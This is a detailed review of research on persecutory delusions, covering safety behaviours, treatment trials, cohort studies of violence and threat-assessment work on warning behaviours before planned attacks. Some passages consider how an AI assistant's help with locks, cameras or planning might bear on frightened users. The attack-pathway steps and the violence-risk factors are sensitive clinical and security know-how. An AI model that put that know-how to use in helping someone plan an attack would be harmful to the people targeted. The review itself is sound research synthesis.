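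Suspicion can persist through an afternoon. If a man is suspicious and watchful at two o'clock and still suspicious at twenty past three, his earlier watchfulness could appear to predict his later suspicion without having contributed to it. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for the earlier level of whatever they were predicting. The links remained statistically significant, though not necessarily the same size.

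The links also remained significant when the researchers allowed for gradual change over the week, and when they let the strength of the effect vary between people. Excluding participants who had answered fewer than 30% of the prompts did not change this, nor did estimating the missing answers statistically. The pattern also held among participants whose persecutory thoughts were severe enough to be likely delusions.

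Participants missed about a third of the prompts, perhaps including some sent when they were most frightened. A hostile encounter could also make someone take precautions at once and brood later, without the precautions causing the brooding. Schönig and colleagues write that their results clearly demonstrate a harmful effect on emotional distress, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, and they acknowledge elsewhere that only experiments can establish cause.

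They also cite two earlier diary studies with different results. In one, people who changed their behaviour because of a threat had more persecutory thoughts the next day. The other examined only social withdrawal, which accompanied persecutory thoughts but did not predict them.

An 80-minute gap could also hide a brief benefit. A man who checks his lock may feel better for ten minutes and worse an hour later, and the diary would record only that he felt worse. Such relief would help explain why people keep taking precautions that do them no good, and why they might thank an assistant for suggesting more.

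### Asking patients to drop their precautions

The best causal evidence comes from the randomised experiment in *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions*. Its 30 patients entered a virtual train carriage and lift, which gradually filled with people. They went in seven times, for about five minutes each time.

The researchers told half the patients that they would get used to the situation and encouraged them to use whatever precautions gave them confidence. They told the other half that they needed to let their defences down to learn that they were safe, and suggested doing almost the opposite of what they usually did. Most patients tended to avoid people's eyes and keep their distance, so some in this group stood toe to toe with the virtual passengers and stared at them.

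In a single day, average conviction in the delusion fell from 80% to 47% among patients who dropped their precautions and from 79% to 68% among those who kept them. Adjusted for starting levels, the difference was 22 percentage points (*d* = 1.3), although with so few patients the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 41 points. Patients then repeated a real outing they had found frightening, such as walking to the local shop, and those who had dropped their precautions found it less distressing (*d* = 0.8).

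Only one group of patients heard in their instructions that their defences were not what kept them safe, so some of the effect may have come from the message itself. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement lasted beyond that day.

Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, tested a full course of treatment with 130 patients whose delusions had lasted at least three months. About half received the Feeling Safe Programme, in which patients work on problems such as worry, sleep and self-confidence and practise going out without their usual precautions. The others received befriending, friendly conversation with the same psychologists, mostly about everyday topics. Both groups had sessions over six months, and the assessors did not know which treatment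 each patient had received.

Average conviction fell from 87% to 49% with the Feeling Safe Programme and from 86% to 60% with befriending. The adjusted difference was about 11 points (*d* = 0.86), and the effect on the overall severity of the delusion was larger (*d* = 1.20). About 51% of patients in the programme recovered (conviction below 50%), compared with 35% in the befriending group. Neither this difference nor the difference in average conviction after a year was statistically significant.

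The effect sizes for conviction in both studies look especially large because the researchers divided the difference between groups by the spread of scores at the start, when everyone's conviction was high because the entry rules required it. By the end, scores were much more spread out because some patients had largely given up the delusion and others hadn't. Dividing by the spread at the end would give a *d* of about 0.8 for the virtual-reality experiment and 0.34, instead of 0.86, for the Feeling Safe trial. The treatment in that trial still worked better than befriending, by 11 points, but an effect size of 0.86 makes the benefit seem larger than it was.

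The Feeling Safe trial also gives limited support to the idea that patients improved because they gave up precautions. Scores on the Safety Behaviours Questionnaire fell by about 41% in the programme and by 36% with befriending, a difference that was not significant (*d* = −0.13). Changes in safety behaviour accounted for only 11% of the programme's extra effect on conviction.

Two other changes accounted for nearly all of that effect when the researchers analysed them separately: patients felt less vulnerable and were more willing to accept that they might be mistaken. Feeling vulnerable is part of threat appraisal, a person's judgement of how likely, near and severe the harm is and whether they could cope with it. However, the researchers measured these changes at the same time as conviction, and accepting that one might be mistaken is close to being less convinced, so the analysis can't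 show which change led to which.

A Danish trial raises a similar doubt about how much patients gain from practice in frightening situations. *Potential Mechanisms of Change in Virtual Reality-based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 254 people with paranoia received cognitive therapy with or without virtual reality. Among those who completed treatment and had full data, the virtual-reality group spent an average of 98 minutes facing feared situations during sessions, compared with 9 minutes for the other group. Paranoia fell by a similar amount in both groups.

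In both groups, reductions in active precautions, such as constant watchfulness, tended to accompany reductions in paranoia. But the researchers took no measurements midway through treatment, so they could not tell which change came first. They also note two other virtual-reality trials in which changes in safety behaviour explained part of the benefit, so the Danish result does not settle whether such changes contribute to improvement.

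### Help with locks and cameras

These studies suggest that precautions can help keep a persecutory delusion going, but how much precautions contribute is uncertain. We can infer that helping someone choose a single lock probably does little to strengthen a delusion. Helping many times a day with routes, hiding places and signs of pursuit is closer to the repeated behaviour in the Hamburg diaries, but that study lasted only a week, so it cannot show whether small effects add up over months.

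None of the experiments tested locks or cameras. In the virtual-reality experiment, the precautions patients gave up were mostly avoiding eye contact and keeping their distance, and the Hamburg researchers combined 14 behaviours into a single score. These behaviours may work differently from a lock, which needs no further attention once fitted unless the person keeps checking it.

A camera seems more likely than a lock to cause trouble, because it gives a frightened person hours of footage to search. Buchanan and colleagues found that looking for evidence was associated with acting on a delusion, but they could not show that the searching came first. Footage might instead reassure someone who sees that nobody came to the door for a month, unless they think their persecutors know about the camera. No study has compared cameras with locks, so the view that cameras are worse is only a reasonable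 guess.

These trials do not show that an assistant can treat someone by refusing to help them protect themselves. The patients had agreed to take part, and a psychologist explained why they should let their defences down and what to try instead. In the Feeling Safe Programme, only 11% of patients began with the part that dealt with feeling safe enough. Most first worked on worry, sleep or self-confidence. Someone whose chatbot refuses to recommend a lock gets none of this preparation, is just as frightened as before, and can find a lock elsewhere.

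The befriending results suggest that friendly conversation may reduce patients' precautions. Patients in that group cut their precautions by about a third, though the therapists mainly aimed to be good company and give them a break from their fears. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of this reduction the conversations caused. It also did not test conversation with a chatbot, which may have a different effect because the patients in the trial had the company of another person when they met their psychologist each week.

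The samples also leave out many people who might ask an assistant for help. The Feeling Safe trial excluded patients in forensic services, and the Hamburg study excluded people who were acutely suicidal or had a recent substance use disorder. Everyone in the treatment trials already had a diagnosis and contact with mental health services. Some assistant users have neither, and some are in real danger and need their precautions.

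The trials in people with delusions mainly measured how strongly participants held the belief and how distressed they were. The Feeling Safe researchers checked medical notes for serious violence and suicide attempts, but 130 patients are too few to show whether treatment makes such rare events less likely. The programme reduced anger slightly more than befriending by the end of treatment, but had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. So there is no direct evidence that a person who gives up a precaution becomes less likely to attack someone or attempt suicide. This gap matters most for weapons, the precaution a therapist could least safely include in an experiment.

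## Which beliefs and emotions precede violence: cohort studies

The treatment trials were too small to show who goes on to attack someone. Cohort studies are better suited because they follow hundreds or thousands of people and compare those who become violent with those who don't. But their results on persecutory delusions conflict, largely because the studies differed in how long after recording a delusion they looked for violence, and in whether they checked that the belief was a delusion.

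### Threat/control-override symptoms and the MacArthur study

Link and Stueve found that psychiatric patients in New York were more likely than other residents to have been violent. Beliefs about threat or outside control, known as threat/control-override symptoms, accounted for the entire difference. People who reported more of these symptoms, or more intense ones, were also more likely to have been violent. The Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, based on interviews with more than 10,000 people in three American communities, also linked similar symptoms to violence. In some analyses, the link was no longer statistically significant after researchers adjusted for drug and alcohol misuse.

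Both studies relied on people's memories. Link and Stueve counted anyone who had ever held such a belief, so a man who hit someone at twenty and first suspected a plot at thirty would have counted as evidence for their theory. They also mostly took answers at face value, even though someone with real enemies would have answered yes too.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study was better designed on both counts. It followed the 1,136 inpatients whose delusions Appelbaum and colleagues had assessed in hospital. After discharge, researchers tried to interview each patient every ten weeks for a year. They also interviewed someone who knew the patient well, and checked hospital and arrest records. They counted only serious violence, defined as assaults that caused injury or involved a weapon, sexual assaults, and threats with a weapon in hand. Over the year, 27.5% of patients committed at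 least one such act.

In 2000 the researchers reported that deluded patients were no more likely than others to be violent in the ten weeks after an interview. This was true at all five follow-ups. It made no difference how convinced, preoccupied or distressed the patients were, how long they had had the delusion, or whether it was about violence.

Threat/control-override delusions did not predict violence either. The odds of becoming violent were 0.71 times as high for patients with these delusions as for other patients (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.10), so a large increase in risk over the following ten weeks seems unlikely.

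The researchers then tried to reproduce the earlier findings with their own data. In hospital, 532 patients had said yes to at least one question about threat or outside control, but the interviewers judged that only 230 had such a delusion. Some of the others had real troubles, such as drug dealers who sat on a patient's front steps and watched him. When the researchers counted everyone who had said yes, and looked at the previous ten weeks instead of the next ten, they found the earlier association with violence at every interview. These patients also tended to be angrier and more impulsive, and the association disappeared once the researchers took that into account.

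An AI assistant that reads a user's account of a plot against them is much like a researcher who accepts every answer without checking it. If the MacArthur pattern holds for chatbot users, which nobody has tested, angry messages would be a better warning sign of violence than the persecutory belief.

Psychotic patients were a minority of the MacArthur sample. Depression was the main diagnosis for 40% of participants and schizophrenia for only 17%, according to Torrey, Stanley and colleagues in a published debate about the study. All participants had also just been treated in hospital, so the results may not apply to people with untreated psychosis.

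### Why timing changes the answer

Delusions come and go, especially during treatment. The number of MacArthur patients rated as deluded fell from 328 in hospital to 190 at the first follow-up, partly because some patients dropped out. Some of the patients counted as deluded had probably recovered before the weeks in which researchers looked for violence.

Suppose a delusion doubles the risk of violence while it lasts, from 10% to 20% over ten weeks, but half the deluded patients recover just after their interview. About 15% of the deluded group will then be violent, so the measured difference between the groups is about 5 percentage points instead of 10. The difference shrinks further if some people in the comparison group become deluded after their interviews.

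Ullrich, Keers and Coid (2014), in *Delusions, Anger, and Serious Violence*, reanalysed the MacArthur data. As before, they found no link when they used delusions at one interview to predict later violence. When they compared delusions with violence that occurred around the same time, several delusions were associated with serious violence. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.90 for the belief that one is being followed, 1.70 for being plotted against and 1.62 for being spied on. If 8% of patients without the belief that they are being followed were violent, an odds ratio of 1.90 would mean that about 14% of those with it were.

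All these delusions were also associated with anger, and their links with violence weakened considerably when the researchers added anger to their model. The one exception was the belief that one has special gifts or powers, which remained associated with violence regardless of the person's anger (odds ratio 1.95). This finding fits poorly with the threat/control-override theory, which predicts no such link.

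Matching beliefs and violence in time makes it harder to know which came first. If a man says in June that he hit his neighbour in the spring and that the neighbour is plotting against him, the suspicion may have led to the blow, or he may have hit the neighbour over a parking space and then begun to fear revenge. That fear might be realistic. Lamsma and Harte (2015), in *Violence in psychosis*, also raise the possibility that the stress of having been violent triggers or worsens psychotic symptoms.

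Comparisons between offenders and other patients raise a similar doubt. *Delusional themes and forensic status in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* reports aggressive themes in the delusions of 69% of forensic patients and 19% of general psychiatric patients. Its design could not show whether those themes began before or after the offence, for example as a later justification.

The 2014 result also needs some caution because the original researchers had tried a same-period comparison themselves and found no overall difference in violence between patients with and without threat/control-override delusions. Ullrich and her co-authors tested delusions individually and combined the repeated interviews in one model, which makes a modest effect easier to detect. But testing many delusions also makes a chance finding more likely, and for some of them the confidence interval came close to 1, which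 means no effect.

The two analyses can both be right, because a delusion may raise the risk of violence while it is active but poorly predict violence over the next ten weeks. The same-period result is probably more relevant to an assistant, since people are likely to write about a persecutor while they are preoccupied with one.

### Anger due to delusions in East London

*The relationship between delusions and violence* (Coid, Ullrich and colleagues, 2013) studied 458 patients in East London after their first episode of psychosis. The researchers asked about the year before each patient's first contact with mental health services, when the patients were mostly untreated. In that year, 26.4% (about 121 people) committed minor violence, 11.8% (about 54) committed serious violence, and the other 62% were not violent.

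The researchers also asked which emotions the delusions had caused. Anger was the only one associated with more violence. Fear and anxiety had no clear association with violence once the researchers adjusted for other factors, and patients whose delusions made them depressed were less likely to have been violent. Delusions of persecution, conspiracy and being spied on were associated with serious violence, and anger appeared to explain the connection.

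This favours the anger account over the idea that any sufficiently frightening belief makes an attack more likely. Fear may still matter, since it may first turn into anger.

The claim that anger explains the link between delusions and violence rests on mediation analysis, which here tests whether a delusion leads to violence by making a person angry. Researchers measure how strongly the delusion is associated with violence, then how much of that association remains among people who are equally angry. If most of it disappears, anger may be the step in between. But it would also disappear if these people had been angry to begin with and their anger had caused both the delusion and the violence.

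In the study, the population-attributable risk of anger due to delusions was 55.9% for serious violence. This is the share of serious violence in the group that would not have happened without the anger, if the anger was the cause. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 118 are seriously violent in a year, the same rate as in East London. Of the 1,000, 250 are angry because of their delusions, and 79 of those 250 are seriously violent, compared with 39 of the other 750. If the angry patients had been seriously violent only as often as the others, 13 of them would have been violent instead of 79, which would remove 66 of the 118 cases, or 55.9%.

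A population-attributable risk of 55.9% does not mean that an angry deluded person has a 55.9% chance of attacking someone. In this example, which uses an invented number of angry patients, 79 of the 250, or 32%, are seriously violent.

The East London study has serious weaknesses. Patients reported their violence from memory, and the researchers did not measure their anger until the interview, after the violence. Someone who has attacked a supposed persecutor may remember being furious because anger makes the attack easier to explain. The researchers also ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance.

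They also could not separate anger that a delusion causes from anger that is part of the delusion. Treating only the anger might prevent violence if the delusion causes the anger, but clinicians need to treat both if the anger is part of the delusion. Appelbaum, interviewed for Psychiatric News' *Threat Delusions Linked to Violence in First-Episode Psychosis*, called the anger pathway plausible and thought treatment for angry thoughts worth testing, but said clinicians should still try to reduce the delusions themselves.

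### Released prisoners

*Association of Violence With Emergence of Persecutory Delusions in Untreated Schizophrenia* (Keers, Ullrich and colleagues, 2014) followed people released from prisons in England and Wales after sentences of at least two years for violent or sexual offences. The researchers reached 967 of the 1,717 participants, after an average of 39 weeks. They used participants' own reports and police records to identify violence.

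Overall, prisoners with schizophrenia were not significantly more violent than those with no psychosis. The difference appeared when the researchers divided them by treatment:

| Group | Violent after release |
|---|---|
| No psychosis | 156 of 742 (21%) |
| Schizophrenia, treated in prison and after release | 13 of 53 (25%) |
| Schizophrenia, treated in prison only | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Schizophrenia, untreated | 8 of 16 (50%) |

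The last row is based on very few people. If two of the eight had not been violent, the figure would have been 38%. The prisoners also chose or happened to receive treatment, so those who went without it may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

The finding on persecutory delusions is based on many more people. At follow-up, 110 people reported such delusions but had not reported them in prison, and they had 3.4 times the odds of violence after adjustment for other factors. New hallucinations and other new psychotic symptoms had no significant association with violence. New persecutory delusions accounted for about 26% of the extra violence associated with untreated schizophrenia.

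However, the researchers identified these delusions with a self-report questionnaire. Participants counted as deluded if they agreed, for example, that a group or organisation was plotting to cause them serious harm. Some of the 110 former prisoners may have been describing real enemies. More than half of the MacArthur patients who reported threat or outside control turned out not to have such a delusion, and two of the three cases that Keers and colleagues describe were men who had returned to their old criminal networks, where somebody might well have been planning to hurt them. Keers and colleagues also did not measure anger due to delusions.

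Serious violence can escape official notice. One of these men thought every day about ways of harming people and had assaulted several friends, one of whom needed hospital treatment. He kept his appointments with his parole officer, who knew nothing about the assaults.

Untreated psychosis might help explain why studies of offenders have conflicting results. *Treatment of Psychosis and Risk Assessment for Violence*, an editorial published with the prisoner study, cites a meta-analysis in which prisoners with psychosis committed less violence after release than other prisoners did. Keers and colleagues suggest that psychosis raises the risk of violence mainly in groups where many people go untreated.

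### When anger rises

Two studies from 2018 followed the same 409 patients after discharge from secure psychiatric units in England and Wales. Researchers rated the patients' symptoms around discharge and again six and twelve months later, using case records and interviews with staff. In the first six months, 14% of patients were violent, and in the next six months, 12.5% were.

Ullrich and colleagues found no association between violence and delusions in general, hallucinations or grandiosity. Suspicion and persecutory ideas were associated with violence, but anger accounted for 84% of that association. They concluded that treatment to prevent violence should focus mainly on the anger.

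In *Shifts in positive and negative psychotic symptoms and anger*, Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2018) examined how changes in symptoms related to violence. They grouped patients by whether their anger was low or high at the start of each six-month period, then tracked how it changed over that period.

| Anger during the six months | Share of periods with violence |
|---|---|
| Low and stable | 4.0% |
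| High, then fell | 12.6% |
| Low, then rose | 21.9% |
| High and stable | 28.2% |
| High, then rose further | 45.1% |

Suspicion was no longer significantly associated with violence after the researchers controlled for anger, but anger was still associated with violence after they controlled for suspicion. They suggest that anger may sometimes come first and help produce a delusion, which then determines the victim. On this view, someone who is furious for another reason might come to believe that a neighbour is persecuting them.

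The same study found that severe delusions that stayed severe were associated with violence independently of anger. The evidence for this is weak, since severe delusions that worsened showed no such association, and there were only 17 violent periods among patients with severe, stable delusions.

These figures probably exaggerate how well anger predicts violence. The researchers learned about both from the same staff and records, and someone who knows that a patient was violent may describe that patient as angrier. They also rated the past month's anger at the end of a six-month period, so the violence could have come first. Coid and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish which came first.

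An earlier study by the psychologist Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, which Coid and colleagues cite, gives better evidence on whether anger comes before violence. It found that higher anger predicted violence in the following week. But most of the participants were depressed, so the study does not show that anger due to delusions has the same effect.

Coid and Ullrich also co-wrote all the studies described so far that identify anger as the link between persecutory delusions and violence. The studies used different groups of patients, which strengthens the evidence, but no independent team has yet tested the whole sequence from delusion to anger to violence with repeated measurements close together.

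### Psychosis seldom comes just before an attack

In *Psychosis Uncommonly and Inconsistently Precedes Violence Among High-Risk Individuals*, Skeem and colleagues (2015) started with 305 violent incidents and asked whether the person had experienced delusions or hallucinations immediately beforehand. The incidents involved 100 repeatedly violent MacArthur patients, who made up 9% of the sample but accounted for half of its violent incidents.

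Psychosis immediately preceded only 12% of the violent incidents, and 80% of the patients had no incident that followed psychosis in this way. So even among repeatedly violent psychiatric patients, most attacks seem to have had other causes.

This conflicts with the East London results less than it seems to. Everyone in the East London study had psychosis, while most of the MacArthur patients had depression or problems with drugs or alcohol. The 12% figure also doesn't show whether delusions raise the risk. If 12% of patients had psychotic symptoms at any given time, symptoms would precede about 12% of incidents even if they had no effect. If only 4% had them, the same figure would suggest a threefold increase in risk.

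Studies of the general population also disagree. *Paranoid Ideation and Violence* pooled individual data from seven surveys and found that paranoid ideas were associated with violence, while other symptoms and disorders explained the apparent effect of hallucinations. *Psychotic Experiences and Risk of Violence Perpetration and Arrest* followed people for six years and found that hallucinations at the start predicted physical violence. Delusions did not, although they did predict arrest. A delusion can fade within six years, so the timing problem may explain why delusions didn't predict violence, but it doesn't explain why hallucinations did.

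### Past violence, drugs, personality and treatment

Several other factors predict violence at least as well as a persecutory delusion does. *Risk factors for violent crime in patients with schizophrenia* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared some of them directly, using the records of 447 people with schizophrenia whom a Chinese hospital had assessed for the courts. Of these, 308 were violent offenders, about half of whom had killed someone, and 139 had not been violent. When the researchers considered the factors together, four remained important.

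Patients with a history of violence had 2.9 times the odds of a violent crime, and those with persecutory delusions had 2.6 times the odds. Patients who had received regular treatment in the previous four weeks had 0.29 times the odds of those who had not, so going without treatment was associated with about 3.4 times the odds. Patients with insight into their illness had 0.30 times the odds of those without it. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell which of the four factors is strongest.

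The researchers chose people according to what they had already done and worked from assessments written after the crime, so this was not a cohort study. They left irritability out of the analysis because too many records had no data on it, so the study can't show whether anger explains the effect of persecutory delusions. Fewer than 1% of either group had a history of drug use, so the results are a poor guide to places where drug use is common.

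In Western studies, the link between schizophrenia and violence is much stronger among patients who misuse drugs or alcohol. The Doctor's Channel describes a Swedish study, led by psychiatrist Seena Fazel, that compared 8,003 people with schizophrenia with about 80,000 others. Patients who also misused drugs or alcohol had 4.4 times the comparison group's risk of violent crime, while patients who did not had 1.2 times the risk.

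The MacArthur study points in a similar direction. According to *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide*, the study's patients without substance misuse were no more violent than their neighbours. But many lived in poor, high-crime areas, and the violence there could have hidden an effect of illness. Among the MacArthur patients with delusions, substance misuse made little difference to the risk of violence, so it is unclear how much it adds to the risk for someone who already has a persecutory delusion.

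Antisocial personality is another strong candidate. In East London, the seriously violent patients were more likely than the others to have antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights. In the MacArthur study, patients who scored high on psychopathy, a related set of traits including callousness and impulsiveness, were more likely to become violent whether or not they had delusions.

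The MacArthur researchers also asked patients in hospital whether they sometimes thought about hurting other people. Among deluded patients, those who said yes were more likely to be violent over the next twenty weeks. The answers also predicted violence among patients without delusions, and adding information about delusions did not improve the prediction. This one simple question did better than a detailed assessment of the delusion, and a user might tell an assistant about such thoughts without being asked.

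### Why withdrawn patients might be less violent

For *A national study of violent behavior in persons with schizophrenia* (2006), Swanson, Swartz and colleagues interviewed 1,410 patients across the United States about the previous six months. About 19% had been violent, but only 3.6%, or roughly 50 people, had committed serious violence. "Positive" symptoms, which are additions to normal experience such as persecutory ideas, were associated with a higher risk of both minor and serious violence, while "negative" symptoms, which are losses such as social withdrawal, were associated with a lower risk of serious violence.

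Minor and serious violence had partly different correlates. Minor violence was associated with substance misuse and social circumstances, and serious violence with psychotic symptoms, depression, childhood conduct problems and having been a victim. The finding on depression conflicts with the East London study, though depression in general may differ from depression caused by a delusion.

Negative symptoms can make it hard to start and organise an action. If that is why these patients are less violent, an assistant that supplied the missing steps could make violence more likely. A simpler explanation is that withdrawn people meet fewer others and so have fewer chances to hurt anyone. In that case, help with organising would matter less than help with finding or approaching someone.

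Coid and colleagues provide a partial test of whether patients are less violent when they have little contact with others or difficulty organising their actions. Social withdrawal was not associated with less violence, although many of these patients lived in hostels or supported housing, where even a withdrawn person meets staff and other residents. Patients with disorganised thinking had, if anything, a higher estimated risk of violence, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The only negative symptom associated with less violence was blunted affect (reduced expression of emotion), and only when it was already high and became worse. There were just five violent periods in that group.

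Some patients with negative symptoms may also be less violent because they feel less anger, as their blunted affect suggests. Coid and colleagues found that negative symptoms were associated with less violence only after they adjusted for positive symptoms, and that rising anger overcame this protective association. But people who show little emotion may look less angry to staff than they are.

The Chinese study seems to count against the ideas that apathy restrains people from violence and that it makes violence less likely by reducing their contact with others. In the study, 29% of the people who had killed were apathetic, compared with 18% of those who had injured someone and 13% of those who had not been violent. However, the non-violent group included people accused of crimes that take some initiative, such as fraud and smuggling, so it may have contained unusually few apathetic people.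 Apathy also did not remain in the model once the researchers accounted for other factors.

Difficulty with organising might limit only some kinds of violence. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the cognitive impairments common in schizophrenia may make reactive violence more likely but planned violence harder. Swanson's figures do not separate planned attacks from impulsive ones, so they can't be used to test this. Planning help could therefore plausibly remove an obstacle to a planned attack, but no study has shown that it does.

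### The features in order of evidence

The table ranks features by the strength of the evidence linking them to violence among people who have psychosis or persecutory beliefs. The ranking considers whether a feature came before the violence, whether different research groups found the same association, and whether the association survived adjustment for other factors. The ranking is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably be swapped.

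| Rank | Feature | Association with violence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past violence or antisocial personality | More violence, with or without delusions | Changes little over time, so gives no clue to when |
| 2 | Drug or alcohol misuse | Much more violent crime in schizophrenia | Added little risk among deluded MacArthur patients |
| 3 | Anger, including anger due to delusions | More violence wherever researchers measured it | Order in time is known mainly from depressed patients |
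| 4 | Thoughts of hurting others | More violence in the following weeks | Comes from one question in one study |
| 5 | Lack of treatment | More violence in schizophrenia | Few untreated patients, and no random allocation |
| 6 | A current persecutory delusion | More violence in most same-period studies | Does not reliably predict later violence, and anger may explain it |
| 7 | Withdrawal or blunted emotion | Less serious violence in some studies | Results conflict, and the reason is unknown |
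| 8 | Fear or anxiety without anger | No clear association | Tested mainly in East London, from memory |

An assistant will often not know about a user's past criminal conviction or drug problem, because users have little reason to mention either when they ask about a neighbour. Anger and thoughts of hurting someone are more likely to appear in what they write.

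## Preparation before planned attacks: retrospective case studies

Cohort studies can show that angry people are more often violent, but they reveal little about what someone does in the days before an attack. Threat assessors, who judge whether a particular person is planning violence, study those days by working backwards from known attacks.

### Reconstructing the path to an attack

According to *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, threat assessment grew out of US Secret Service work after several attacks on public figures. Assessors focus more on what a person does and communicates than on the person's characteristics. To learn which behaviour matters, researchers use court files, police reports, letters and psychiatric assessments to reconstruct what each attacker did and in what order.

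Retrospective case studies often describe the events leading up to an attack as a pathway. *Warning Behaviors* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2016) lists the steps as grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. A man who believes that his neighbour is plotting against him might start to think about striking first, find out when the neighbour is at home, get a weapon and then find a way into the building. He could stop at any point, but studies of completed attacks leave out people who stop.

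The method works only for planned violence. If someone attacks on impulse, there may be no earlier sign to find.

### Warning behaviours

In 2012 the psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight "warning behaviours" that suggest the risk of a planned attack is rising. Four could plausibly appear in messages to an AI assistant. The definitions come from *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* and, for "last resort", the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services.

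- **Fixation** is an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while the person's work and social life deteriorate.
- **Pathway behaviour** is research, planning or preparation for an attack, or carrying it out.
- **Leakage** is telling a third party about an intention to harm the target.
- **Last resort** is growing desperation, in which the person shows by words or actions that violence seems the only option left.

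The other four are identifying with soldiers or past attackers, committing a first act of violence unrelated to the plan, showing a burst of activity related to the target, and threatening the target directly.

Fixation is probably the least useful of these signs in people with persecutory delusions, since many of them think about their supposed persecutors for much of the day. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* also cautions that fixation alone does not predict violence. Last resort may be more informative, because someone who still sees another way to be safe has less reason to attack. But *The concept of last resort in threat assessment* (2025) notes that researchers have studied it too little, given its apparent link with imminent violence.

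It is unclear whether telling an assistant about a planned attack counts as leakage. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the third party who receives the leak can be an online audience, but a private conversation with a chatbot may have no human audience. Leakage can also come too late to help. In the Tree of Life case, the only post that met the definition appeared about a minute before the attack.

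In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 adults, nearly all in the United States, who said they had explicitly threatened someone between 2015 and 2020. They compared the 133 who said they had later committed or attempted violence with the rest.

| Behaviour | Later violent (133 people) | Not violent (124 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway behaviour | 68% | 19% |
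| Fixation | 67% | 31% |
| Leakage | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat to the target | 83% | 73% |

When the researchers analysed all eight behaviours together, pathway behaviour was one of three that still helped to distinguish the groups. It was associated with about four times the odds of violence. But 23 of the 114 people who reported research or preparation had not been violent, and that share would probably be much larger in a group where violence was less common.

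The survey is weak evidence. Participants were paid online workers who described their own past behaviour, and people who remember an attack may also remember planning it. The researchers excluded 88 of the 345 respondents for giving inconsistent answers to a repeated question. Some doubtful answers may remain, since 24 of the 133 violent participants reported an attempted or actual homicide, which seems very high for an online survey. The study also did not select people with psychosis.

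### Attacks on public figures

Researchers know most about attacks on politicians and royalty, because these leave unusually good records. *The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) covers 24 attacks by individuals in Western Europe, excluding terrorism. Ten of the attackers were psychotic at the time. Thirteen were pursuing a highly personal grievance or cause, usually a delusional one, and all thirteen had some mental disorder. Nine others had political motives shared with other people, and none of the nine was known to have a mental disorder.

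At least eleven attackers had given some warning, in some cases for years. They had put up posters, filed lawsuits, told friends of their plans or sent confused and threatening letters. Nearly all the psychotic attackers had given such warnings. But James and colleagues found no attacker who had directly threatened to kill the person they later attacked.

About three quarters of the attacks involved known or likely planning, but the planning usually took only days. An earlier American study by Secret Service researchers Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil described planning over weeks, months or years. If the European pattern holds for people who use AI assistants, they could complain for a long time and then prepare an attack in only days.

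The researchers had psychiatric assessments for only half of the European attackers and relied on public records for the rest. Other studies give similar proportions. The attacker was psychotic in 11 of 23 attacks on British royalty between 1778 and 1994. Hoffmann, Meloy and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks on German public figures, 1968-2004*, studied 14 attackers and found that many were severely mentally ill, especially among those whose attacks could have killed. The German study is only partly independent of the European one, because 11 of the 24 European attacks took place in Germany.

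### People who write, turn up or force their way in

Far more people pester public figures than attack them. James, Mullen and colleagues (2009), in *Stalkers and harassers of royalty*, drew 275 cases from the files of the police unit that protects the British royal family. The files contained evidence of serious mental illness in 84% of cases and persecutory preoccupations in 21%. Palace staff and police had passed on the strangest letters and incidents, which probably raised the 84% figure.

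People's motives seemed to affect whether they tried to get past security. Of the 16 people pursuing a personal quest for justice, 11 tried and eight succeeded. Of the 22 who wanted help with their troubles or protection from supposed persecutors, only two tried. Eight people believed that a member of the royal family was behind their persecution. Six of the eight were hostile, but only two tried to get past security.

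The comparison suggests that people who ask a powerful person for protection may behave differently from those who demand redress, but these groups are small and the researchers deliberately included extra cases of people who breached security. Mental illness did not explain the difference, since only two of the 16 people seeking justice appeared mentally ill.

James, Farnham and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to public figures and association with approach*, avoided some of the problems of retrospective research by recording information while cases were open. All 126 cases came from a risk assessment company and involved worrying messages to a prominent person. Violence was too rare to study, so the researchers counted attempts to get physically close to the target, such as turning up at an office.

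Fifty-one of the 126 had a grievance, a category that includes people who blame a public figure for their supposed persecution. Fourteen of those 51 later approached. Thirteen of the 14 had threatened a clearly defined future action, compared with 19 of the 37 who stayed away. Deadlines and other signs of urgency made no clear difference. People whose threats seemed meant only to cause distress rarely approached.

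A specific intention may therefore matter more than urgent language, although the researchers tested many features without correcting for chance findings. An approach also falls far short of an attack. Only four of the 126 people seemed to have made threats in self-defense against an expected attack, the motive closest to a persecutory delusion. Three of the four approached, but four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

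Britain set up a joint police and mental health team, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, on the recommendation of the royal family study. New Zealand has a similar service. *Liberty or life*, an account by one of its clinicians, says the service has dealt with more than 700 referrals, about half of them for people with a psychotic illness. Some write to members of parliament to plead for help against delusional persecution. Many had dropped out of treatment or had never had any.

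### Planned and impulsive violence in psychosis

The best count of planned violence by people with serious mental illness comes from British Columbia, Canada. *Exploring the nature and prevalence of targeted violence* (Almond, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) examined the files of all 293 people whom the province's courts found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder between 2001 and 2005. About 19% had committed planned, goal-directed violence. Everyone in this group had delusions, roughly a third had hallucinations, and more than 90% had shown at least one warning behaviour.

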